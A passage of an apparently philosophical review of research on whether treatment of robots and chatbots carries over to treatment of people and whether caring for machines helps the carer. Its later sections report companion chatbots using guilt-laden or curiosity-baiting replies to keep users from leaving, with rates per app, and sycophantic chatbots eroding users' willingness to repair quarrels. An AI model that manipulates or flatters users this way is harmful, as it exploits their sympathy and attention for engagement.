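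In the first experiment, the odds that people would cooperate with the new partner were about half as high after meeting a supposed bot as after meeting a supposed human (odds ratio 0.48). But people who had met a bot were also more likely to suspect that the new partner wasn't real. Harrell and Traeger then changed how they paired people, which removed this difference in suspicion, but the odds of cooperation were still about a quarter lower after a bot (0.74). People had felt less empathy for the bot before the game began, and this explained part of the later drop in cooperation.

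People also cooperated more with the next person if their earlier partner had kept copying their previous move, rewarding cooperation and punishing betrayal. This was true whether they had thought the partner was a bot or a human. In the second experiment, the effect had worn off by about the fifth round. People whose partner had always betrayed them cooperated less with the next person. That effect took a few rounds to appear and then lasted to the end of the game.

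This is good evidence that dealing with a machine can affect how people treat one another, at least for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence that people form habits by practising on machines. Harrell and Traeger adjusted their results for how much each participant had cooperated in the first game, to isolate the partner's influence. But the argument from character is about the participants' own behaviour, and the adjusted results don't show whether being selfish towards a bot made them more selfish towards people.

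### What the machine does to people

In some experiments, people were treated unfairly by a machine or watched one, but did not treat it well or badly themselves. Longoni (2025) reports that, in work with four colleagues, people were less willing to punish unfair behaviour by humans after an AI had treated them unfairly. Kim and McGill showed people machines that seemed to have emotions. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* reports that people who had seen robots do things such as dance were more likely to support harsh conditions for workers, such as replacing their meals with shakes. Kim and McGill think that when machines seem more human, people start to see humans as more like machines.

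If they are right, seeing human qualities in a machine could lower a person's opinion of human beings. This is awkward for defenders of concern for robots, who tend to assume that such a person will be gentler in general. LSE also reports a study in which the effect was reversed, so it does not occur under all conditions.

A machine that is too agreeable may cause another kind of harm. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for a quarrel and repair it. Gu and colleagues hypothesize that people who get used to giving curt orders to compliant machines may start to talk to one another the same way, which they call "norm leakage". They say nobody knows how long such effects last or how large they are outside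 the laboratory, and that some people may learn patience from machines instead.

Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, tested whether a machine could make people kinder. Sixty people read about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman with family and money troubles, and then discussed her with either a humanoid robot called Pepper or a voice chatbot. The machine spoke in either an empathetic or a neutral tone. Participants then said how many hours they would volunteer to stuff envelopes for Katie's fundraiser. On average, they offered 3.0 hours after talking with the neutral chatbot and 4.6 after talking with the empathetic one. The averages for the two versions of the robot fell in between, and the differences were not statistically significant.

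With 15 people in each group, Darwesh and colleagues could easily have missed a real difference. The test statistics they report also do not fit a sample of 60. Because every participant talked to a machine, the experiment cannot show whether doing so made people more generous than reading the story alone would have. It also provides little evidence about kindness to robots, because the robot was asking for help on someone else's behalf.

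These experiments give the man with the robot dog little reason to change how he treats it. In Harrell and Traeger's experiments, people cooperated less after playing with a bot, however the bot had played. If contact with machines itself makes people less cooperative, he has reason to spend less time with his robot dog, but patting it instead of hitting it may make no difference. Only Bernays and colleagues varied how people treated the machine, and they used a chatbot, so they did not test physical treatment such as hitting.

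### Whether it matters that the machine seems conscious

In *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, Guingrich and Graziano explain how carry-over might work. They argue that people understand one another through schemas, which are mental models of what a certain kind of thing is like. When a robot or chatbot seems conscious, people apply their schema for people to it. Whatever they then practise on the machine, such as shouting to get their way, becomes part of how they deal with anyone who fits that schema. Like social recognition theory, this would explain why treatment of robots could carry over to people when treatment of toasters would not.

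Garg and Sengupta followed 18 families with voice assistants for an average of 58 weeks and found that the aggressive tone children used for commands sometimes carried over into their conversations with family and friends. One parent said that when he ignored his son, the boy would start shouting, because he thought that what worked on Google would work on his father too. This is one of the few long-term studies. But it had no comparison group, and children without voice assistants also shout at their parents, so the assistant may not have caused the boy's shouting.

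The experiments with adults fit the theory less well. On Guingrich and Graziano's account, a partner that seems less like a person should have less effect on how people treat one another. Yet the participants who became harsher or less cooperative had been told their partner was a machine, and those in Harrell and Traeger's second experiment felt less empathy for it than others felt for a partner described as human.

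They could answer that people may ascribe a mind to a machine without realising it. They cite an experiment by Banks in which 469 people's explicit answers about whether a robot had a mind did not match how they explained its behaviour. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to first measure how conscious a machine seems to each person, then check whether the people who see more of a mind in it also show more carry-over.

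### Video games, slaughterhouses and cruelty to animals

Because there is little direct evidence, philosophers often argue from cases that researchers have studied for longer. Violent video games are the most obvious comparison, since players know that nobody gets hurt. Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* observes that people who play *Grand Theft Auto* do not try to run anyone over in the car park at work. But psychologists have argued for decades about milder effects. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, conflict, partly because their authors disagree about which studies to trust. Where researchers do find a link between violent games and later aggression, it tends to be small, and critics doubt that the games cause the aggression.

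The comparison with robots is imperfect in both directions. Players usually shoot to win, whereas the man with the robot dog hits it to hear it whimper. He also physically strikes a solid object in his living room, and according to Science Focus, people respond more strongly to robots with bodies than to characters on a screen. So even if games are harmless, beating robots might not be. But experience with games shows that many people can enjoy pretend violence for years without becoming noticeably violent.

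Slaughterhouse workers have to override any pity they feel many times a day, which is the kind of hardening Kant suspected in butchers. Some studies suggest that they are more aggressive towards people than other workers and feel less empathy for animals, but the evidence is not conclusive. Any differences may also arise because the work is dangerous and exhausting, or because it attracts people who are already less squeamish. Slaughterhouse workers kill for a wage, not for pleasure, so they resemble the technician who dismantles old robots more than the man who beats one for fun. Since it is uncertain whether killing real animals makes them more violent, we should be even less sure that smashing machines makes people more violent.

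Cruelty to animals is a better match for the man's motive. People who torment animals are more likely than others to be violent towards people, and many writers have taken this as support for Kant. But a child who grows up in a violent home may hurt both the cat and his little brother without one having led to the other. Cruelty to animals would then be a warning sign, not a cause. Cruelty to robots might also be a warning sign, so a teacher who saw a pupil torturing a lifelike robot would have some reason to ask about the pupil's home life. It would be a less reliable sign, because children also take machines apart out of curiosity.

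### The dispute over the comparison with animals

In *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018) reject the comparison between robots and animals because animals suffer and robots do not. They accept that people can train both and get attached to both, and that both can help or harm us. But they think the comparison is misleading about moral status, legal liability, and how the treatment of humanoid robots affects the way people treat one another.

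The University of Melbourne article takes the other side, although it also presents the opposing case. It asks readers to imagine a robot that cannot talk but staggers when attacked, tries to run away and begs bystanders for help. Such a robot might arouse pity or cruelty more strongly than any character in a story, and the article suggests this could affect how people treat living things even if they know the robot feels nothing. Animals may be at greater risk than people because the law protects them less, and children may be affected most because their characters are still forming.

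Johnson and Verdicchio are right that nobody can take a finding about cruelty to dogs and apply it to robot dogs. But this doesn't show that beating a robot has no effect on the person who does it. That depends on whether people respond to what they believe or to what they see, as in the dispute between Sweeney and Flattery, and no argument about the nature of robots can settle it.

The treatment of animals also provides an example that supports Johnson and Verdicchio. John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) notes that people think it acceptable to slaughter some animals and not others. A farmer may send pigs to the abattoir and still sit up with a sick sheepdog. If he can distinguish between pigs and dogs, although both can suffer, other people can presumably distinguish between robots and human beings.

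### Habit, discrimination and catharsis

The farmer illustrates what we can call the discrimination hypothesis, that people learn how to behave towards robots and how to behave towards people without confusing the two. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025) leaves open whether this is true of AI assistants. It contrasts the hypothesis with the "computers are social actors" theory, which holds that people respond to computers much as they respond to one another. The habit hypothesis, which Guingrich and Graziano call "practice", predicts instead that both good and bad behaviour towards robots carries over to people.

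A more hopeful idea, the catharsis hypothesis, is that people who take out their anger on machines will spare other people. Guingrich and Graziano call this "relief". The designer Michal Luria and colleagues have proposed objects for this purpose, including a cushion that vibrates when someone stabs it with a sharp tool and shakes harder with each added tool until they all fall out. Luria also suggests a humanlike bust that reacts as if in pain when people throw knives at it.

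Guingrich and Graziano are sceptical that venting helps, and research on anger mostly supports them, though none of it used a robot that screams. Several studies have found that people who vent their aggression become no less aggressive, and sometimes more so. But Guingrich and Graziano go too far when they conclude that writing angrily to a chatbot would only make people more aggressive towards others. One of the studies they cite found that writing about anger did not relieve it, which is a reason to doubt that venting helps but not evidence that it does harm.

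A single experiment could distinguish these hypotheses if it ran long enough. Suppose researchers gave robot dogs to several hundred adults for three months. They would tell some to be kind to the dog, some to be rough with it and some to treat it as an appliance. A fourth group would get no robot. A month after taking the robots back, the researchers would put everyone in a situation where a stranger was slow, clumsy or rude, and record how each person responded. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts. It includes the possibility, suggested by the experiments with bots, that contact with machines is harmful however people treat them.

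| Hypothesis | People who were rough with the robot | People who were kind to it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Treat the stranger worse than the appliance group does | Treat the stranger better than the appliance group does |
| Discrimination | Treat the stranger as everyone else does | Treat the stranger as everyone else does |
| Catharsis | Treat the stranger better, especially if they had been angry | Treat the stranger as the appliance group does |
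| Contact | Treat the stranger worse than people without a robot do | Treat the stranger just as badly |

More than one of these may be true. Treatment of robots might carry over to treatment of people in small children but not in adults, or with more lifelike robots but not with today's. An ethics committee would also be unlikely to let researchers tell children to hit a robot for three months, so the question is hardest to study in children, the group people worry about most.

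For now, the safest guess about adults seems to be that the discrimination hypothesis holds for lasting character, while some mood and manner carry over briefly. People already speak differently to their boss, their dog and their baby. The habit hypothesis is more plausible for young children, who are still learning these distinctions, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal.

### Which arguments depend on the answer

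If the way people treat robots has no lasting effect on the way they treat other people, Flattery's argument fails at its first premise. Darling's case for legal protection would lose its Kantian support, though she could still appeal to the feelings of people who love their robots. The claim that social robots corrupt their owners would also fail. So would Coeckelbergh's hope that people might practise kindness on robots as pilots practise in simulators, since such practice is useful only if it carries over to the real situation.

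It is less clear whether Kant's duty to oneself depends on treatment of robots affecting treatment of people, because a man's compassion might fade without any change in his behaviour. But if he remained as kind to people as before, even in hard cases, it would be difficult to say what he had lost.

Sparrow's expressive claim does not depend on whether treatment of robots carries over to treatment of people. Neither does van der Rijt and colleagues' objection to deferring to machines, or Inger's complaint if Poul breaks a robot she is fond of.

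Balle's argument mostly holds as well. If saying good night to the robot frees Inger from her old quarrel for ten minutes, she benefits for those ten minutes even if she is no kinder to people afterwards. But the dinner with the lost tourists was so valuable partly because Balle's friend felt more open towards the world for some time afterwards. None of these experiments tested whether caring for a robot can produce that kind of carry-over effect.

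## Whether caring for a machine does the carer good

So far, we have only assumed that Inger sleeps better after saying good night to the robot. Benefits to the carer can justify concern for robots only if real people get them. Many researchers have asked whether machines make people feel better, but most have studied what people get from receiving a machine's attention, whereas the arguments from Løgstrup, Aristotle and Kant are about what people get from giving attention.

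### Giving care and getting attention

A man who tells a chatbot about his divorce may feel better because something seemed to listen. That gives him a reason to use the chatbot again, as with any useful product, but it doesn't show that caring about the chatbot does him any good. By contrast, when Inger asks the staff to leave a lamp on for the robot, any good it does her comes from giving care.

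De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, draws the same distinction using attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their parents. In this theory, attachment means seeking comfort when distressed, and caregiving means wanting to comfort someone else who seems distressed. De Freitas argues that AI companions, chatbots built for lasting emotional relationships, arouse both. He asks researchers to measure the two separately, because feeling responsible for a machine may affect people differently from seeking comfort in it. Few have done so, which makes most of the evidence hard to apply to Balle's argument.

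### The robot seal and the switched-off seal

PARO, a Japanese robot shaped like a baby harp seal, is the best-studied machine that people can care for. It weighs about as much as a newborn baby, moves its flippers and tail, and coos when stroked or spoken to. Care homes use it mainly with people who have dementia. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a systematic review, counts seven studies in which PARO had significant effects on wellbeing, including two on loneliness and three on mood. Some of the early trials were very small. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* lists one from New Zealand that compared 17 people who spent time with PARO with 17 who did crafts, watched films or played bingo. In the same study, people touched the robot and talked to it more than they did with the resident dog.

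Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, ran a much larger trial, with 415 residents of 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. Residents in the first group spent 15 minutes alone with PARO three afternoons a week for ten weeks. The second group did the same with a PARO that had its robotic features disabled, and the third received only usual care. Research assistants then coded videos of the residents.

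Residents given the working seal looked at it and talked to it more than residents given the disabled one did. They also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents who had only their usual care, though both differences were small (0.20 and 0.12 standard deviations). But the working seal did not significantly improve mood or agitation compared with the disabled one, and care staff's ratings of agitation did not differ between the three groups. The residents with usual care also had nobody visiting them with something new, so some of the improvement may have come from the visit.

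The disabled seal is the most interesting part of the trial for Balle's argument because it could not respond to anyone, so whatever the residents got from it did not come from the seal's attention. They may have enjoyed holding and stroking it. *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO*, a review of research in care settings, gives a hint of this, since families in one study described PARO as something to love, though it also quotes a relative who thought it was "somebody to talk to", which is closer to getting attention. However, residents with the disabled seal did not show significantly more pleasure than those with usual care. They only spent less time with a neutral expression. If a stuffed seal does nearly as much for people as a robot, there is little reason to buy the robot.

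More recent evidence is inconclusive. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) analysed 85 residents of Japanese group homes, where staff put PARO, a robotic seal, on a table in the common room for an hour either once or three times a week. After a month, the residents' symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups. The burden that staff reported fell by about three points more in the three-times-a-week group, but this benefit went to the staff, while it was the residents who petted the seal. The staff also knew how often they had put PARO out when they scored their burden. The trial had no group without PARO, and the pandemic cut it short in March 2020, so the data are about six years older than the paper.

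Trials in dementia care also cannot show whether people like Inger, who knows what her robot is, would benefit. Some residents may take PARO for a live animal, in which case they are making the same mistake as the man who jumps into the canal to save a shop dummy.

### Helping, teaching and looking after

Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, studied helping directly, though their participants only imagined it. They asked 129 people in Japan to read a short story about a relative's housework robot that had broken down. Depending on the version, the reader either repaired the robot or just moved it to the next room, or watched the relative do one or the other. Readers who imagined repairing the robot themselves thought it more capable of feeling pleasure than those who imagined moving it, and were more reluctant to throw it away. Reading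 about the relative's repair had no such effect.

Tanibe and colleagues explain this by saying that people expect a good deed to have a beneficiary, and imagine one if none is obvious. They did not ask whether the readers felt any better, so the experiment is not evidence that helping benefits the helper. It does raise a problem for the claim that people can care for a robot while knowing exactly what it is. If helping makes a robot seem able to enjoy the help, a person who looks after one every day may gradually become less sure of what it is. Inger, for example, might begin by pretending that the robot minds the dark and end up half believing it.

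Children can gain something more definite from helping a machine. In an experiment published in 2012, the Japanese researchers Fumihide Tanaka and Shizuko Matsuzoe had children aged three to six teach English verbs to a small "care-receiving robot", their term for a robot that needs children's help. Teaching the robot helped the children learn the verbs. But this benefit probably comes from going over the material, as it does when pupils teach one another, and a child could have it without pitying the robot.

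Other robots have little purpose except to be looked after. The Japanese company Groove X sells Lovot, a warm robot on wheels that does no housework and raises its arms for a hug. An owner who feels happier with a Lovot might be happier because she has something to look after, or because she likes its warmth or the way it follows her around. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare the ordinary Lovot with one that was just as warm and attentive but never seemed to need her.

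### Trials of companion chatbots

The newest and largest studies are about chatbots, which are not social robots because they have no body. These studies mostly measure what people get from a machine's attention.

In the short term that attention seems to help. De Freitas summarises experiments by himself and others in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The conversations brought relief each day for a week, but the effect did not build up. In another trial he describes, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand.

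The benefit is harder to find over several weeks. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either chatted with Replika, a popular companion app, or played word games for ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the groups did not differ in loneliness or in the quality of their social lives. People who saw Replika as more human reported that it had helped their relationships more, but they scored no better on a separate scale of social health. Their reports may therefore reflect how much they liked Replika more than what it did for them.

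Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model's internal activity to make versions that acted more or less eager for a relationship with the user. They then had 2,028 British adults talk to one of these versions every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 people had a single conversation. At first people rated the eager versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones on a 100-point scale, but after 20 sessions the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of a conversation grew over the month and was about 6 points higher on average with the eager versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to habits in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

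Heavy chatbot use is associated with worse outcomes, but it is unclear which causes which. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for how they scored at the start. But the participants chose how long to talk, and a person having a bad month may both talk to a chatbot more and see friends less. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

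In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) spent about a year following users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 answered the second. In the second survey, those who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The links were weak, and because the survey measured all three at once, low wellbeing could have come first.

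One recent experiment gives better evidence about cause, though not about companionship. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Kraut and Yang (2026) report that 625 active ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, and it was still lower two weeks after they had gone back to using AI. But 84.4 per cent of participants used AI mostly for work, so they may have been less lonely because they had to ask colleagues for help instead. If so, a machine can reduce people's contact with one another even if nobody cares about the machine.

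These results apply only partly to robots. An app is in its user's pocket all day and can talk about anything, whereas most social robots have a small repertoire and stay in one room. Robots should therefore be less likely to replace time with friends. But people can hold a robot and see it get stuck under a chair, so it may arouse more care than a screen does. Balle mentions a man who compared losing his Jibo, a talking home robot, with the pain of losing his mother to dementia. As manufacturers put language models into robots, the results for chatbots will become more relevant.

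### When the machine seems to need you

*Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest descriptions of people caring for a chatbot. It draws on 582 posts about mental health that Replika users wrote on Reddit between 2017 and 2021. Many users felt that Replika had needs they had to meet. One felt guilty for neglecting it and pictured it waiting by the phone. Another told Replika that it was going to be deleted, and it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked other users how to cope with the guilt. Several believed that their own low moods had made their Replikas depressed, and one called this "raising" a depressed Replika.

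Some of these users also seem to have enjoyed being needed. One wrote that they and Replika helped each other "get through the day". But more posts described harmful experiences (218) than good ones (144). Laestadius and colleagues call the pattern emotional dependence, and think it differs from ordinary overuse of technology because users put themselves in Replika's place and sometimes gave its supposed needs priority over their own distress. The post counts do not measure how common the harm is, because the researchers searched for words such as "depression" and "lonely", and because people who are content with an app have less reason to write about it.

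The posts still matter for Balle's argument, because these users did much of what Balle recommends. They responded to an apparent need without first asking whether anyone had it, and many of them knew that Replika was a program. A user who worries all evening about Replika is, in one sense, not thinking about herself, but it is hard to call her free. If she takes soup to a sick neighbour, she can stop when he gets better or tells her he doesn't need more help. Replika's expressions of loneliness return whenever she closes the app, because a program generates them and no amount of attention can end them. Guilt also tends to turn people's attention back to themselves, and she will soon be wondering what sort of friend she is.

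A robot that needs less care might do its carer more good. Inger's robot doesn't prompt her to do anything, and it won't cry if she forgets the lamp one evening. She can therefore stop looking after it more easily, which may also make it easier for her to benefit.

### Whether machines use up care that people need

The sociologist Sherry Turkle is the best-known critic of robot companionship. According to Balle, she worries that robots may become easier and more agreeable to be with than people, so that people increasingly choose robots and end up lonely. Balle shares this worry and adds that people may give robots feelings they would otherwise give to other people, but he wants to see long-term research before accepting such a bleak forecast.

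Zhang and colleagues now provide some long-term research, which is consistent with Turkle's forecast but doesn't establish it. Guingrich and Graziano's experiment gives the forecast less support. One and two weeks into the study, people who chatted with Replika wanted company and someone to talk to more than people who played word games, although the difference had disappeared by the end. If Replika had been satisfying their need for company, they should have wanted company less. Laestadius and colleagues also found that most lonely users said they were already lonely before they downloaded the app.

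Time is limited, so a man who spends an hour comforting a chatbot has one less hour for his sister. It is less clear whether sympathy is limited in the same way. De Freitas suggests that it might be. He proposes that some users withdraw from other people because they have moved their caring to the machine, not just because they find comfort there. If he is right, users who feel responsible for an AI should withdraw more than others who get just as much comfort from it. No one seems to have tested this prediction yet.

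*Empathy for and From Embodied Robots* raises the opposite possibility, that dealings with robots might build people's empathy for one another and make it more resilient. Ordinary experience gives some support to both possibilities. Parents do not love their first child less when a second arrives, but a nurse who has comforted people all day may have little patience left for her husband. She may also have become kinder over 20 years of such days. If sympathy can run short in an evening and still grow over a lifetime, an experiment lasting an hour could give the opposite result from one lasting years.

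The objection is therefore strongest when someone nearby is going without care. De Freitas lists old people who have lost family or pets among those most at risk, because they have few others to care for. But for the same reason, their care for a machine may take nothing from anyone. If Inger has outlived her friends and her cat, and the staff do not want her looking after them, the robot may be one of the few things she can still care for. The home would do better to give her a real cat or introduce her properly to the lonely man across the corridor, but if it does neither, taking the robot away would not make anyone less lonely.

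### Appeals that companies stage for profit

If people benefit from caring for machines, manufacturers have a motive to make machines look needy, as Balle concedes. He imagines a friendly robot that harvests its owner's data for a company. Even so, he thinks a deliberately provoked response can sometimes be good, because people provoke one another's sympathy on purpose too, and this does not make sympathy bad.

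Companies already do this with chatbots. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps reply when users say goodbye. The researchers had a language model pose as a user on six apps, exchange a few messages and then say it was leaving, 200 times on each app. They classed a reply as manipulative if, for instance, it made leaving seem hurtful or promised something to a user who stayed.

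| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), does not use these appeals, so companies can evidently build a companion without them.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the appeals on 1,161 people, who each chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. People who got an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average, while those who read that the chatbot had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds. The least effective of the five tactics was a plea that the chatbot existed only for the user and needed them, which kept people chatting for 42 seconds. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed, but curiosity did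 in some cases. Anger led people to write more but not to stay longer. One participant wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", but many were simply polite, including one who assured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

So this experiment does not show that companies can capture people's compassion in 15 minutes, although De Freitas later cited it in support of that idea. The Replika posts suggest that it may take weeks or months. But the experiment does count against the hopeful view that when a staged appeal gains the company extra minutes, the user also benefits from having cared. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after an appeal, and in three quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Politeness was more common than curiosity or annoyance, but being polite to a chatbot while trying to leave is very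 different from benefiting by caring about it. Balle's comparison with human tricksters also overlooks scale. A beggar faking a limp has to win over each passer-by himself, whereas a company can test thousands of appeals and keep the ones that work.

Companies can also make money from what people tell their machines, as in Balle's example of the robot that harvests data. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt fairly comfortable sharing personal information with every version of the chatbot, and slightly more comfortable with the eager ones.

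Løgstrup holds that whoever trusts another person puts some of their own life in that person's hands. A user who opens up to a character because it seems lonely puts some of her life in the hands of a company, which may use what she says to keep her talking or to sell her something. She may think instead that she is holding some of the character's life in her hands. Balle has to weigh this further risk against the benefit, though it does not make her openness bad.

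### What nobody has measured

None of these researchers measured release from self-absorption, the benefit Balle promises. They measured loneliness, mood, agitation, attachment and the time people spent with others. How much company people have may not show how self-absorbed they are, since a popular man may think constantly about himself and a hermit who watches birds all day may hardly do so. A machine could therefore relieve people's self-absorption for an hour while leaving them as lonely as before, or relieve their loneliness by giving them more chances to talk about themselves.

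Balle's argument depends on Inger no longer going over the quarrel with her sister. Psychologists can study this more ordinary change, even if Løgstrup might have said that no instrument can measure incurvature. They already have questionnaires for rumination, the habit of dwelling on one's troubles, and they can message people at random moments to ask what is on their minds. Asking people whether they are thinking about themselves might make them start, so it would be better to ask for a sentence about whatever they were just thinking. Raters who did not know the purpose of the study could then judge how much of the sentence was about the writer.

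Suppose researchers recruited several hundred adults who knew that robots feel nothing, and randomly assigned them to five groups for two months. The first group would get a robot that occasionally seemed to need something, such as a lamp at night or help when it got stuck. The second would get the same robot, just as attentive but without the needs. The third would do a daily puzzle, and the fourth would look after something alive, perhaps by walking a neighbour's dog. The fifth would carry on as usual. The researchers would not mention self-absorption, so that participants would not deliberately try to reduce it.

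If Balle is right, people with the needy robot should think about themselves less than people with the attentive one. If they do no better than the people with puzzles, the robot works as Murdoch's kestrel does, by holding their attention, not through empathy. If the dog walkers do much better than anyone else, it may matter after all that a dog can benefit from the care. The researchers should also read what the people with the needy robot were thinking about instead of themselves. Someone who has stopped brooding over her sister but lies awake worrying about the robot would score well on such a test without being any better off.
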